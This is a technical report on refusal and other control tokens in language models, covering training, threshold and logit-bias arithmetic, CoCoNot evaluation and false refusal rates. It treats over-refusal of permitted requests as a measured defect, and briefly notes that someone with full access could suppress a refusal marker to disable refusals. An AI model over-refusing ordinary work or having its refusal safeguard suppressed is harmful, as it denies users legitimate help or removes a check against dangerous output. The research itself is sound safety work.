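# Control tokens that both classify and steer language models: refusal, pause, think and function tokens

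## Special tokens, next-token probabilities and earlier control codes

A control token is a symbol that developers add to a language model's vocabulary so that one position in its output represents a decision, such as whether to refuse a request or answer it, reason at length or reply at once, or call a piece of software or continue in prose. The symbol corresponds to no ordinary text, and a chat program can hide it from the user. Control tokens are appealing because they might both classify requests and steer replies. The probability the model assigns to the token before writing it can serve as a score, for instance of how likely a request is to call for a refusal. Once written, the token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the rest of the reply, so it can influence what follows.

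In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) argue in general terms that one added token can do both jobs, revealing what a model already knows about a request and guiding the text it writes next. They see the same pattern in tokens for pausing, thinking and calling functions. The similarity is not obvious, because in some of these methods the model never predicts the token.

### How a model picks its next token

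Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words take one token each, but words in other languages often take more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve words of a German title by Einstein. A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can read or write.

Given some text, the model looks up a vector for each token in an input matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. It passes these vectors through its layers and arrives at a single vector h for the last position. An output matrix also has one row per vocabulary entry, and multiplying h by row i gives a number z_i, the logit or raw score of entry i. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

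p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature τ of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, a higher τ flattens the distribution, and a lower τ sharpens it. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a language model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". If the model outputs "all", that word is added to the context, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Every later prediction depends on this earlier choice, which is why a control token can steer the text that follows it.

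Next-token probabilities can also classify text. Lecture slides from Stanford give the example of asking a model for the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A control token works the same way but replaces the word with a reserved symbol. This helps because a refusal in plain English can open with "Sorry", "I can't" or a correction of the question. The probability of refusing is then spread over many first words, some of which also open helpful answers, while a dedicated token represents it with a single probability.

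### Adding the token and training it

The easiest way to add a control token is to use a vocabulary slot that already exists. Developers often leave spare entries for this purpose, but they can also reuse the slot of a faulty entry. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers disabled a faulty entry that stood for a space plus a newline, and later used its slot for a token that separates files. The vocabulary stayed the same size, so no matrix had to change shape.

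If the vocabulary has no free slot, the developer adds one row to the input matrix and another to the output matrix. The output row is used to compute the token's logit, so it does the classifying. The network receives the input row when the token is in the context, so that row does the conditioning. Some models use a single matrix for both purposes, and *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) notes that in these models one new row serves as both the input and the output row.

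The new rows need starting values. The standard function in the Hugging Face library fills them at random, so *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026) warns that two runs on identical data can start from different vectors unless the developer fixes the random seed. *PyroDash* (2026) adds a token with which a small model hands its work to a larger one. It instead starts its new rows at the average of the rows for full stops, newlines and end-of-text tokens, plus a little noise.

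Averaging causes a problem when several new tokens start at the same mean, because they are then identical. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that fine-tuning did not fully separate such tokens. That work concerned new tokens for a recommender system, and a handful of control tokens is presumably an easier case. Still, if [refuse] and [respond] start with the same output row, they get the same logit on every prompt until training separates them.

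The training itself is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training on pairs of prompts and desired responses. The developer puts the right control token at the head of each response and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For one example with tokens s_1, s_2 and so on, the loss is

L = − Σ_t m_t log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1))

where m_t is 1 if position t counts and 0 if the developer leaves it out. Leaving positions out is called loss masking. Developers commonly mask the prompt, since they want the model to answer users and have no need for it to imitate them.

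The loss mask determines how a control token can be used. If the loss includes the token's position, the model learns to predict it. If the developer masks that position, the token stays in the context, and the losses at later positions still train its input row. But at every unmasked position the softmax treats the token as a wrong option, so training adjusts its output row to lower its logit, and there is no reason to expect its probability to carry much information about the prompt.

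Padding tokens, which fill up short training sequences, are the extreme case. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that masked the loss on padding and kept padding from mixing with the surrounding tokens, so the padding token's vector received no training signal.

### One token, two jobs

Write x for the prompt, c for the control token and y for the response. The chain rule of probability gives

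p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The factor p(c | x) is the probability of the token given the prompt alone. Training moves it towards the frequency of c among similar prompts in the training data, which makes it a classifier of x. Like any classifier, it depends on the labels in its training data and their proportions, so a training set with a high proportion of refusals will tend to produce high refusal probabilities. The factor p(y | x, c) is the distribution over responses conditioned on both the prompt and the token.

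A model could classify prompts well but write responses that ignore the token, or choose the token badly but then follow it. Forcing a token also differs from letting the model choose it. If a developer forces [respond] on a prompt where the model gave [refuse] a probability of 0.99, the model has to continue from a pairing of x and c that was rare in its training data. The equation doesn't predict what y will be in that case, and only experiments can show it.

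A model without control tokens makes the same decision implicitly. Summing over the possible values of c gives p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | x, c), where c is now a hidden label. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this to a model trained on a mix of Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences in the context can shift the model's implicit estimate of the source enough that it writes in Reddit style. They write that this estimate "belongs to whoever writes the context". If the label is supplied as an input, the model no longer needs to estimate it. A model that predicts its own control token still makes the estimate, so a clever prompt can still shift it, but the developer can read the token's probability and override the decision.

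Methods in this field differ mainly in where c comes from:

- A person or a program writes the token into the input to select a kind of output. The usual name for such a tag is a control code. Only p(y | x, c) is in use, and the model need not be able to predict c.
- The designer inserts the token at set positions and masks the loss there. Pause tokens, which give a model extra steps of computation before it answers, began this way. The token's presence reflects no judgement about the particular prompt, and there is no useful p(c | x) to read.
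- The model predicts the token and then reads it back as context, as with refusal tokens. Both factors are in use, and a developer can step in between them.

### Thresholds and logit biases

Stepping in takes very little machinery. Suppose that only two tokens matter at the start of a response, [refuse] with a logit of 1 and [respond] with a logit of 3. At temperature 1, the refusal probability is

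e^1 / (e^1 + e^3) = 1 / (1 + e^2) ≈ 0.12

Greedy decoding picks [respond], and the model answers. Sampling would pick [refuse] about one time in eight, so a user who repeated the question could get either an answer or a refusal.

A threshold T replaces both rules, and the model writes [refuse] whenever that token's probability exceeds T. At T = 0.1, the model refuses because [refuse] has a probability of 0.12, even though [respond] is more than seven times as likely. The alternative is to add a constant, called a logit bias, to one token's logit. A bias of 4 on [refuse] raises its logit to 5, against 3 for [respond], and its probability to 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. Jain and colleagues mostly used thresholds and tried a bias of 4 as a substitute.

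With two tokens and greedy decoding, these are the same tool. Let a be the logit of [refuse] and b the logit of [respond]. The threshold rule writes [refuse] when

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)) > T

Rearranging gives e^(b − a) < (1 − T)/T. Taking logarithms and moving a to the other side gives

a + ln((1 − T)/T) > b

This is greedy decoding with a bias of ln((1 − T)/T) on [refuse]. At T = 0.1 the bias is ln 9, or about 2.2, which matches the example, where adding 2.2 to 1 gives 3.2, just above 3. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to no bias, and higher thresholds correspond to negative biases, which make refusals rarer. A bias of 4 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.018, so the model refuses much more readily than at 0.1.

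The match between the bias and the threshold rule fails under sampling. With a bias of 2.2, the refusal probability in the example is 0.55, so the model would refuse only about half the time, while the threshold rule refuses every time. The match also fails with more than two tokens. Adding a third token with a logit of 3 lowers the unbiased refusal probability to 0.06. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the model answers under the threshold rule. With the bias, however, the refusal token's logit of 3.2 is still the highest, so greedy decoding refuses.

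### Measuring a control token

The standard measures treat one outcome as positive, here a refusal. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of requests deserving a refusal that the model refuses. The false positive rate is the share of requests deserving an answer that the model refuses. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by predicted probability, finding the gap in each group between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

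If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests that it should refuse and 20 of 100 that it should answer, its true positive rate is 0.9, its false positive rate is 0.2, its precision is 90/110, or 0.82, and its F1 score is 0.86. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of refusals in either group, so it can increase both true and false positives.

F1 also depends on the proportion of requests that a model should refuse. The main test set that Jain and colleagues used has 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer, so a model that refused everything would score 0.84. A high F1 on this set is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

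### Politeness tags, CTRL and SteerLM

Tags that condition a model's output are older than chatbots. The English "you" can be translated into German as the familiar "du" or the polite "Sie", and the English sentence often doesn't show which to use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) addressed this problem in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*. They used grammatical rules to label the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, then added a matching tag to the end of the English sentence. They tagged only half of the labelled sentences so the system would still work without a tag, and put random tags on half of the neutral ones so it would learn to ignore irrelevant tags.

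On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", the system produced 351 polite translations with no tag and 1,728 with the polite tag. With the informal tag, it produced 1,831 informal translations. The paper's compliance figures, 96% and 98%, count neutral translations as compliant. Even with the polite tag, the system translated "You foolish boy" in the familiar form, presumably because the rest of the sentence so strongly suggested it. The user chose the tag, and Sennrich and colleagues left predicting it from the English text to future work.

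In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters. They put a code at the start of each training sequence to name its source, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. A user could then write the code for reviews and add a rating of 1.0 to get a negative review or 5.0 to get a positive one.

CTRL could also classify text, but only indirectly. The model had learned p(text | code), so Keskar and colleagues applied Bayes' rule, p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) p(code), to rank the likely sources of a passage. This requires an existing text, a separate score for every code and a prior chosen by hand. They used a uniform prior because the real proportions of the training data favoured the big sources too heavily. The rankings were also sensitive to small edits. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie."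 changed the top source from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought attribute tags to chat models. It scored responses from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, toxicity and humour, and placed the scores between the prompt and the response. A person sets these values when using the model. In a test on 100 provocative prompts, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 had a moderate effect, and an automatic classifier's average toxicity rating rose from 0.063 to 0.104. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes as a weakness that the original method has no explicit step to make responses match the requested values.

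Jain and colleagues note that a model can also predict such tags to help itself respond. For SteerLM, Dong and colleagues trained two models. The attribute model read a prompt with its finished response and predicted the scores, with the loss on the scores alone. The answering model did not predict scores but read them with the prompt and wrote the response, with the loss on the response alone. Swapping the order of the scores and response and moving the loss mask turns the format for training a classifier into one for training a conditioned generator.

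SteerLM therefore both classified and steered, but with separate models. Its classifier estimated p(c | x, y), the probability of a tag given the prompt and the finished answer, whereas deciding how to respond requires p(c | x), the probability given the prompt alone. For the answering model to learn p(c | x), the tag must come before the response and be included in the loss, as it is with Jain and colleagues' refusal token.

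## The refusal token: how it is trained and what it changes

Jain and colleagues add a new token, [refuse], to the start of every refusal in the training data and another, [respond], to the start of every other response. They leave the rest of the text unchanged and use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the added token included in the loss. The model therefore learns both to predict the token from the prompt and to write a response that fits it. After training, it begins each reply with one of the two tokens.

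William_S (2023) had proposed the idea almost two years earlier in *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The suggestion was to train a model to write the marker "SORRYDAVE" before each apology and to remove the marker before the user sees the reply. The developer could then measure the probability of a refusal directly and look for users whose requests often came close to being refused. Suppressing the marker would show safety testers what the model can do when its refusals fail. The post had no experiments, but Jain and colleagues ran some and also tried a separate token for each kind of refusal.

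*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a way to estimate the probability of a refusal without a new token, by adding up the probabilities of typical refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry", at the first position of the reply. Like the refusal token, this method needs only one pass through the model and no finished response. But someone has to write the list of openings, and the method misses refusals that start in other ways. With a refusal token, the training data determine what counts as a refusal.

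### What counts as a refusal in CoCoNot

Jain and colleagues took their refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues released in 2024. Dangerous requests are only one part of it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, drew on a pool of 6,526 CoCoNot requests in five categories, which gives an idea of the proportions:

| Category | What is wrong with the request | Requests in the pool |
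|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | It asks for harmful content | 2,596 |
| Humanizing | It treats the model as a person, for instance one with a body | 1,500 |
| Incomplete | It lacks needed information or rests on a false premise | 1,092 |
| Unsupported | It needs an ability the model doesn't have | 1,049 |
| Indeterminate | It is too ambiguous or unsettled to have one answer | 289 |

The word "refuse" is somewhat misleading, because a [refuse] token trained on CoCoNot means that the model will not do what the user literally asked. The response may be a flat refusal or a correction. For example, one of the incomplete requests asks when Amelia Earhart became a famous pastry chef, and the dataset's response explains that she was an aviator and never a pastry chef. *VISTA* (2025), which needed examples of models declining to answer, left out the incomplete and indeterminate requests because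 their responses contain no explicit refusal or expression of uncertainty.

CoCoNot also has contrast data, which are harmless, answerable requests that closely resemble the ones a model should refuse. A pair of questions in *Refuse without Refusal* illustrates the idea: "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that has learned to react to the word "shoot" will get one wrong.

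### The set-up and the judge

For the main experiments, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a large collection of synthetic conversations, and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot. Some runs added about 1,000 contrast examples, whose responses begin with [respond]. For comparison, they trained models on the same data without the tokens. Jain has since published several of the trained models on Hugging Face, including one with a single refusal token and one with several.

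The test queries, 1,000 that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer, also come from CoCoNot, so the results show how well the model learned that dataset's criteria for refusal. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of requests.

Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, and it agreed with hand-assigned labels about 91% of the time. An error rate of 9% is large compared with the effects in question, and the choice of judge can matter a lot on this dataset. Inspect Evals' *The Art of Saying No*, a re-run of the CoCoNot test by a UK government team in September 2025, reports scores for GPT-4o under three different judges. GPT-4o answered 82.9% of the contrast queries with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 95.8% with GPT-4, so its false refusal rate was about 17% or 4% depending on the judge.

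The disagreement was even wider on incomplete requests, where GPT-4o's compliance rate ranged from 0.9% to 24.4% depending on the judge, which makes sense if many of the responses are like the one about Earhart. Jain and colleagues used the same judge for the models with and without the token, so a judge that is generally too strict or too lenient should distort the difference between their scores less than the scores themselves. The judge could still favour one model if the token changes the style of the responses, for example by making refusals blunter and easier to recognise.

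### Results without a threshold

The first comparison uses no threshold, so the model picks its own token. The last column below gives the share of the other 1,000 queries that the model correctly refused. It was calculated for this report from the F1 score and the false refusal rate, not taken from Jain and colleagues.

| Training data | Token | F1 | False refusals | Correct refusals (implied) |
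|---|---|---|---|---|
| With contrast data | No | 0.918 | 18.2% | 91% |
| With contrast data | Yes | 0.940 | 13.3% | 93% |
| Without contrast data | No | 0.900 | 31.8% | 92% |
| Without contrast data | Yes | 0.914 | 32.9% | 95% |

With contrast data, the token led the model to refuse more of the queries it should refuse and fewer of those it should answer. The improvement looks real but is small. The false refusal rate fell from 18.2% to 13.3%, about 19 fewer false refusals among 379 queries. That difference is a little under two standard errors if one treats the two sets of responses as independent.

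Without contrast data, F1 also rose, but only because the model refused more of the queries it should refuse. False refusals rose by 1.1 percentage points, which is about four queries and probably noise.

The contrast examples reduced false refusals more than the token did. Adding them to the training data of a model without the token cut the rate from 31.8% to 18.2%, and adding the token then lowered it by about another five percentage points. Collecting contrast data is therefore the better choice for a developer who can do only one of the two.

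Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models. The token produced a clear gain on Llama 3.1 but only a small gain in F1 on a Mistral model, where false refusals increased. Since refusing more often can by itself raise F1 on this test, the Mistral gain could come from more frequent refusals, with little improvement in telling the queries apart. The evidence that a token by itself reduces false refusals therefore comes from two closely related Llama models.

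One plausible reason the token helps, even though both models see the same examples, is that it explicitly labels every training example at the same place. The model then doesn't have to learn from the wording alone which responses are refusals. But the label can't supply information missing from the training data, which may be why the token didn't reduce false refusals when there were no contrast examples.

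### How refusals spread to other questions

A control token's probability tends towards its frequency among similar training prompts. In the runs without contrast data, practically every training prompt that resembled a CoCoNot request led to a refusal. The 379 test queries resemble such requests by design, so a model that has learned its training data well will refuse many of them. With 1,000 contrast examples to 10,000 refusals, refusals still outnumber answers ten to one among similar prompts. The model can then reduce its training loss by picking up finer differences between them, though its starting point still favours refusal.

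Jain and colleagues examined the problem in a separate experiment. They trained models to refuse questions whose answers change over time, then tested them on other material, including TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that a model should attempt. In runs that used Alpaca, an older collection of instructions and responses, the refusal rate on TriviaQA rose from about 0% to 15%, even though the models had not been trained to refuse trivia. Presumably they had learned to respond to features that the two kinds of question share, such as being short and asking for a fact.

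Adding as many contrast questions as refusals prevented the rise, which fits the same explanation. If half of the short factual questions in the refusal-related data have answers, being short and factual no longer predicts a refusal, and the model must rely on other differences between the two halves. The CoCoNot runs used only one contrast example for every ten refusals, so those models might well have made fewer false refusals with more contrast data.

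*Refuse without Refusal* splits safety responses into the statement of refusal ("I can't help with that") and the reasons for it, and finds that training on the reasons alone reduces false refusals while preserving safety. This is in some tension with refusal tokens, because a [refuse] token is a uniform statement of refusal placed at the start of every refusal. If such statements encourage a model to refuse on superficial grounds, the token might increase false refusals. The Llama 3 results with contrast data suggest otherwise, but the Mistral result does not. It would be useful to test the two ideas together by training on a refusal token followed only by reasons.

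### Does the token commit the model to an answer?

So far the token has acted as a classifier. For it to steer as well, the response has to follow it. Jain and colleagues compared the token the model wrote with the judge's verdict on the text that came after:

| Token written | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| [refuse] | 1,019 | 29 |
| [respond] | 46 | 277 |

The response was a refusal in 97% of cases after [refuse] and an answer in 86% of cases after [respond]. Overall, token and text agreed in 94.5% of cases. Refusals are so common here that the two would agree about 65% of the time even if they were unrelated. The judge differed from human labels on about 9% of responses, so some of the 75 mismatches (5.5%) are probably its mistakes, and 94.5% is about the highest agreement it could be expected to measure.

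These counts include 1,065 refusals, but only 1,000 of the test queries call for one, so at least 65 of the refusals were false. The best model in the main comparison made only about 50 false refusals, so the counts presumably come from a different run and are not a breakdown of the 0.940 result.

A more serious limitation is that the model chose the token itself in all of these cases. A request for bomb-making instructions makes both [refuse] and an apology likely, so the two would appear together even if the token had no effect on the text. High agreement is necessary for steering but doesn't prove that steering occurs. Stronger evidence would come from overriding the model's choice, as a developer does by setting a threshold, and checking whether the text changes.

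Repeated sampling gives a partial test. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each query and checked whether all five made the same decision. All five agreed on 87% of queries with the token and on 81% without it. A model without a token can shift towards an answer or a refusal at each of the first few words it samples, whereas a model with a token mostly decides in a single draw, provided the rest of its response follows the token.

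The gain is six points, and there may not have been room for much more, because ordinary models also commit early to refusing or answering. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few tokens are usually enough to tell whether a model is refusing. It also tests seven models without refusal tokens at a temperature of 2.0, which makes sampling very random. About 92% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding still got a refusal when it sampled. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent response that did not refuse.

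Their remedy is to generate the first few tokens greedily and compare them with a list of refusal openings. If the text keeps matching, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise the program discards these tokens and samples a response from scratch. This raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3%, and other responses typically took only 2% to 4% longer. A refusal token should allow a simpler version of this, since a developer could pick the first token greedily and sample the rest. The five-sample test doesn't show whether the model would still follow that token at such a high temperature.

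The 81% for the model without a token is roughly consistent with other work. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds each. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, the decision changed between seeds on 23.6% of prompts, so it was stable on about 76%. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), which leaves more room for change than two. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, where it isn't obvious that the model should refuse. A token wouldn't remove that doubt. If a model gives [refuse] a probability of 0.5, five samples will agree only about 6% of the time, even if the text always follows the token.

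### Disclaimers followed by answers

If the counts and the samples come from similar runs, the mismatches must be concentrated on particular queries, where the model repeatedly departs from its token. Suppose instead that mismatches were random and equally likely on every query with the same token. Five responses after [refuse] would then all be refusals with probability 0.972^5, or about 0.87, and five responses after [respond] would all be answers with probability 0.858^5, or about 0.46. Weighting these by how often each token occurred gives full agreement on about 77% of queries, even if the model wrote the same token every time, whereas Jain and colleagues found 87%.

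Humanizing requests are one case where this happens, partly because of the labels. If a user asks a model for its favourite season, it might write that, as an AI, it has no preferences, and then make a case for autumn. CoCoNot teaches that kind of disclaimer under [refuse], but Jain and colleagues told the judge to count a disclaimer followed by an answer as answered. If the model opened with [refuse], the response therefore counts as a mismatch, even though its first sentence fits the token.

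The judge's rule is reasonable. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels training data by whether each response complies with the request, used the same rule for its human annotators. They marked a disclaimer about the model's abilities as noncompliance if nothing followed it, and as compliance if the model then answered. But a single token at the start has to summarise a response that first gives a disclaimer and then answers. A third label for partial answers, like Larsen's, would at least separate these responses from cases where the model wrote [refuse] and then complied without hesitation. Those cases would be much more worrying for anyone relying on the token to block dangerous requests.

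The opposite mismatch, a refusal after [respond], matters to anyone who wants to use the token to turn off refusals. William_S foresaw that a person with full access to a model could disable its refusals by suppressing the marker, and suggested training the model to refuse some requests even without it. The marker's probability would then be a lower bound on the probability of a refusal. Jain and colleagues did not train for this, but 46 of the 323 responses after [respond] were refusals. The model generated [respond] itself in these cases, so the count doesn't measure how often it would still refuse a dangerous request if someone forced that token.

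## Setting refusal rates with thresholds and category tokens

Developers want different refusal rates for different products. The developer of a homework helper for children might accept many false refusals to avoid a few harmful answers, while one selling a model to security researchers might make the opposite tradeoff. Without control tokens, developers usually train several models on different proportions of refusals. Jain and colleagues instead train one model and set its refusal rate afterwards by moving the threshold at which it writes [refuse].

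### Sweeping the threshold

To sweep a threshold, a developer runs the model on labelled test queries and records the probability of [refuse] for each one. Suppose four requests deserve a refusal and have refusal probabilities of 0.98, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.08. Four others deserve an answer and have probabilities of 0.45, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01. The same eight numbers then give a different result at each threshold:

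| Threshold | Correct refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Plotting correct refusals against false refusals gives a curve on which each point is the same model at a different threshold. The curve depends on how well the model's probabilities rank harmful queries above harmless ones. In this example, refusing the last harmful request also means refusing two harmless ones, because they have higher probabilities. Changing the threshold can't fix that ranking, but better training data might.

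A curve based on [refuse] tokens runs from a 0% refusal rate at a threshold of 1 to 100% at a threshold of 0. A curve based on refusals in the text may not reach either extreme, because the model sometimes refuses after [respond] and answers after [refuse].

Counting refusals in the text also takes a lot of computation. Trying 20 thresholds on the 1,379 CoCoNot test queries would take 27,580 responses if the developer generated new ones for each threshold, and a judge would have to assess each response. Jain and colleagues describe a sweep that needs one forward pass per query, or 1,379 in all. The developer reads the token's probability from each pass, without generating a response, and uses these probabilities to compute the results for every threshold.

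Sweeping thresholds without generating full responses assumes that the text will follow the token. When the model chose its own token, the text and token disagreed in about 5.5% of cases. Disagreement is probably more common at unusual thresholds, which more often force a token the model would not have chosen. A sensible procedure would be to use the sweep to find a few promising thresholds and then generate full responses at those.

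Refusals can also be predicted in models without refusal tokens. *Do Stop Me Now* trained a simple classifier on the probabilities that seven such models gave to the first token of a reply. The classifier compared each chat with its three nearest neighbours and sorted it into one of four types: refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation. Accuracy ranged from 97.4% to 99.8%. The test was fairly easy, since the refusals came from plainly harmful requests, most of the other chats came from everyday instructions, and no chats were deliberately chosen to resemble another type. A developer who disagrees with the classifier's prediction also can't change the reply by inserting a refusal token, because these models don't have one.

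### One token for each category

*Do Stop Me Now* also found that some incomplete requests, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, produced first-token probabilities close to those for harmful requests. A developer might well want to treat the two differently, because explaining how to make a weapon could do serious harm, while guessing at a missing sentence wastes only a little of the user's time.

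William_S had suggested using two markers so that the refusal threshold could differ by type of request. "SORRYDAVE" was for requests such as a racist joke, and "HELLNODAVE" was for requests such as bomb-making instructions. The model would refuse if the first had a probability above 50% or the second had one above 1%. Jain and colleagues implemented a similar idea with five tokens, one for each CoCoNot category. Each token replaces [refuse] at the start of refusals in its category, and [respond] is unchanged. The method needs a category label for every refusal in the training data, which CoCoNot provides.

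With several refusal tokens, there is more than one way to apply a threshold. Category thresholding works as follows:

1. Read the probabilities of the five refusal tokens.
2. Find the most probable one.
3. Write that token if its probability exceeds the threshold, and otherwise write [respond].

Sum thresholding changes the quantity that the developer compares with the threshold:

1. Read the probabilities of the five refusal tokens.
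2. Add them together.
3. If the total exceeds the threshold, write the most probable refusal token, and otherwise write [respond].

The two rules can disagree when a request fits several categories. Imagine that a user asks "Which one is better?" with no earlier conversation, and the model produces these probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| [respond] | 0.55 |
| [incomplete] | 0.16 |
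| [indeterminate] | 0.14 |
| [unsupported] | 0.09 |
| [humanizing] | 0.04 |
| [safety] | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.3, category thresholding leads to an answer because the highest refusal probability is only 0.16. The five refusal probabilities add up to 0.45, so sum thresholding leads to a refusal that starts with [incomplete]. The probabilities leave it fairly uncertain whether to answer, and even more uncertain what is wrong with the question. Uncertainty about what is wrong should affect only the choice of category, but category thresholding lets it affect the decision to refuse as well.

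Greedy decoding has the same problem. If [respond] had a probability of 0.4 and each of five refusal tokens had 0.12, the model would answer even though refusal had a combined probability of 0.6. Replacing one refusal token with five can therefore lower the refusal rate even if the total probability of refusal stays the same.

The rules can differ only so much, because the sum of the five probabilities is between one and five times the highest one. Sum thresholding at T therefore refuses everything that category thresholding refuses at T. Category thresholding at T/5 (0.02 when T = 0.1) refuses everything that sum thresholding refuses at T.

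Sum thresholding suits a developer who wants to control the overall refusal rate, since the total estimates the same thing as the probability of a single [refuse] token. Category thresholding lets the developer set a separate threshold for each kind of request and leave some categories to ordinary decoding. If the thresholds differ, the developer needs to check every category that has one, not just the most probable category. Suppose "SORRYDAVE" has a probability of 30% and a threshold of 50%, while "HELLNODAVE" has a probability of 5% and a threshold of 1%. Checking only "SORRYDAVE" wouldn't trigger a refusal, but William_S's rule checks both and refuses because "HELLNODAVE" is above its threshold.

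### Suppressing one category at a time

If each token controls its own category, preventing the model from writing it should reduce refusals of requests in that category. Jain and colleagues suppressed the five tokens one at a time. Refusals fell in the matching category for four of the tokens, but the rate hardly changed for Humanizing.

The most likely reason is that the model can write a Humanizing refusal without the Humanizing token. Statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal preferences" are common in synthetic conversations and on the web because chat models have produced so many of them. A token can steer the model only as far as training made the text after it differ from the text after other tokens. If a disclaimer is a natural reply to a question about the model's feelings whichever token comes first, then p(y | x, c) barely depends on c, and suppressing the token has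 little effect.

Another explanation is that the model switches to a related refusal token. Suppose it gives [humanizing] a probability of 0.90, [unsupported] 0.06 and [respond] 0.04. Suppressing [humanizing] raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, so greedy decoding picks [unsupported]. This could easily happen with a question such as "What did you have for breakfast?", which treats the model as a person and also asks about something it can't do. Recording which token the model writes after the suppression would distinguish the two explanations. A developer could deal with the second by suppressing both tokens, but the first would require different training data.

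### A lower threshold for two categories

Jain and colleagues also tried to improve the model's overall performance with the category tokens. Applying a threshold of 0.1 to two of the five categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and the false refusal rate from 11.6% to 11.9%. These figures imply that the model correctly refused about 938 of the 1,000 queries that called for a refusal, up from about 917, and made about one more false refusal among the other 379.

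The same threshold of 0.1 on a single [refuse] token gave a false refusal rate of 22.8%, or about 86 queries. With no threshold, the single-token model in the main comparison had a rate of 13.3%, or about 50 queries. Lowering the threshold on a single token makes the model more cautious about every kind of request, including kinds it already refused too often. With category tokens, the developer can lower the threshold for just the categories where the model answers requests it should refuse.

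This is good evidence that separate thresholds are useful, but it exaggerates their advantage over a single token. The single token was tested with a threshold of 0.1, and a higher one would have caused fewer false refusals. A fairer comparison would choose thresholds that give both models the same false refusal rate, then compare their correct refusals. Without a threshold, the single-token model made about 932 correct refusals. The category model with its two thresholds made about six more correct refusals and five fewer false ones, a difference that could be noise.

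The results before thresholding are also consistent with the problem of split probabilities. The category model made fewer correct refusals than the single-token model (917 against 932) and fewer false ones (44 against 50), which would be expected if dividing the refusal probability among five tokens makes [respond] the most likely token more often. Part of the gain from lowering the threshold may come from undoing that effect.

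Jain and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the evaluation queries themselves, which is another reason for caution. Five categories form ten possible pairs, and each pair allows many thresholds, so some combination will look good partly by luck. The sweep takes little compute, which makes it easy to try many settings and increases this risk. An improvement of 0.011 in F1 is small enough for this to matter. Choosing the thresholds on one set of queries and reporting the results on another would fix the problem.

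### Does a probability of 0.8 mean 80%?

A developer can find a good threshold by trial even if the token's probabilities are badly calibrated, but calibration matters when choosing one in advance. Suppose that answering a request the model should refuse is nine times as bad as refusing one it should answer. If p is the true probability that a request deserves a refusal, refusing is better when 9p > 1 − p, so the right threshold is 0.1. This calculation doesn't justify using 0.1 if the token's probabilities are wrong.

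Jain and colleagues report an adjusted calibration error of 0.13 for the refusal token, which fell to 0.08 after temperature scaling. As *UniGuard* (2026) explains, this means fitting the softmax temperature on held-out data, which can reduce overconfidence without changing the predicted class. With two tokens and a temperature τ, a probability p becomes p′, where

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/τ) ln(p / (1 − p))

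At τ = 2, for example, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 stays at 0.5. With two tokens, temperature scaling never changes the order of the queries, so the curve of correct against false refusals stays the same. Only the threshold that gives each point on the curve changes. A threshold of 0.1 on the scaled probability is equivalent to about 0.012 on the original.

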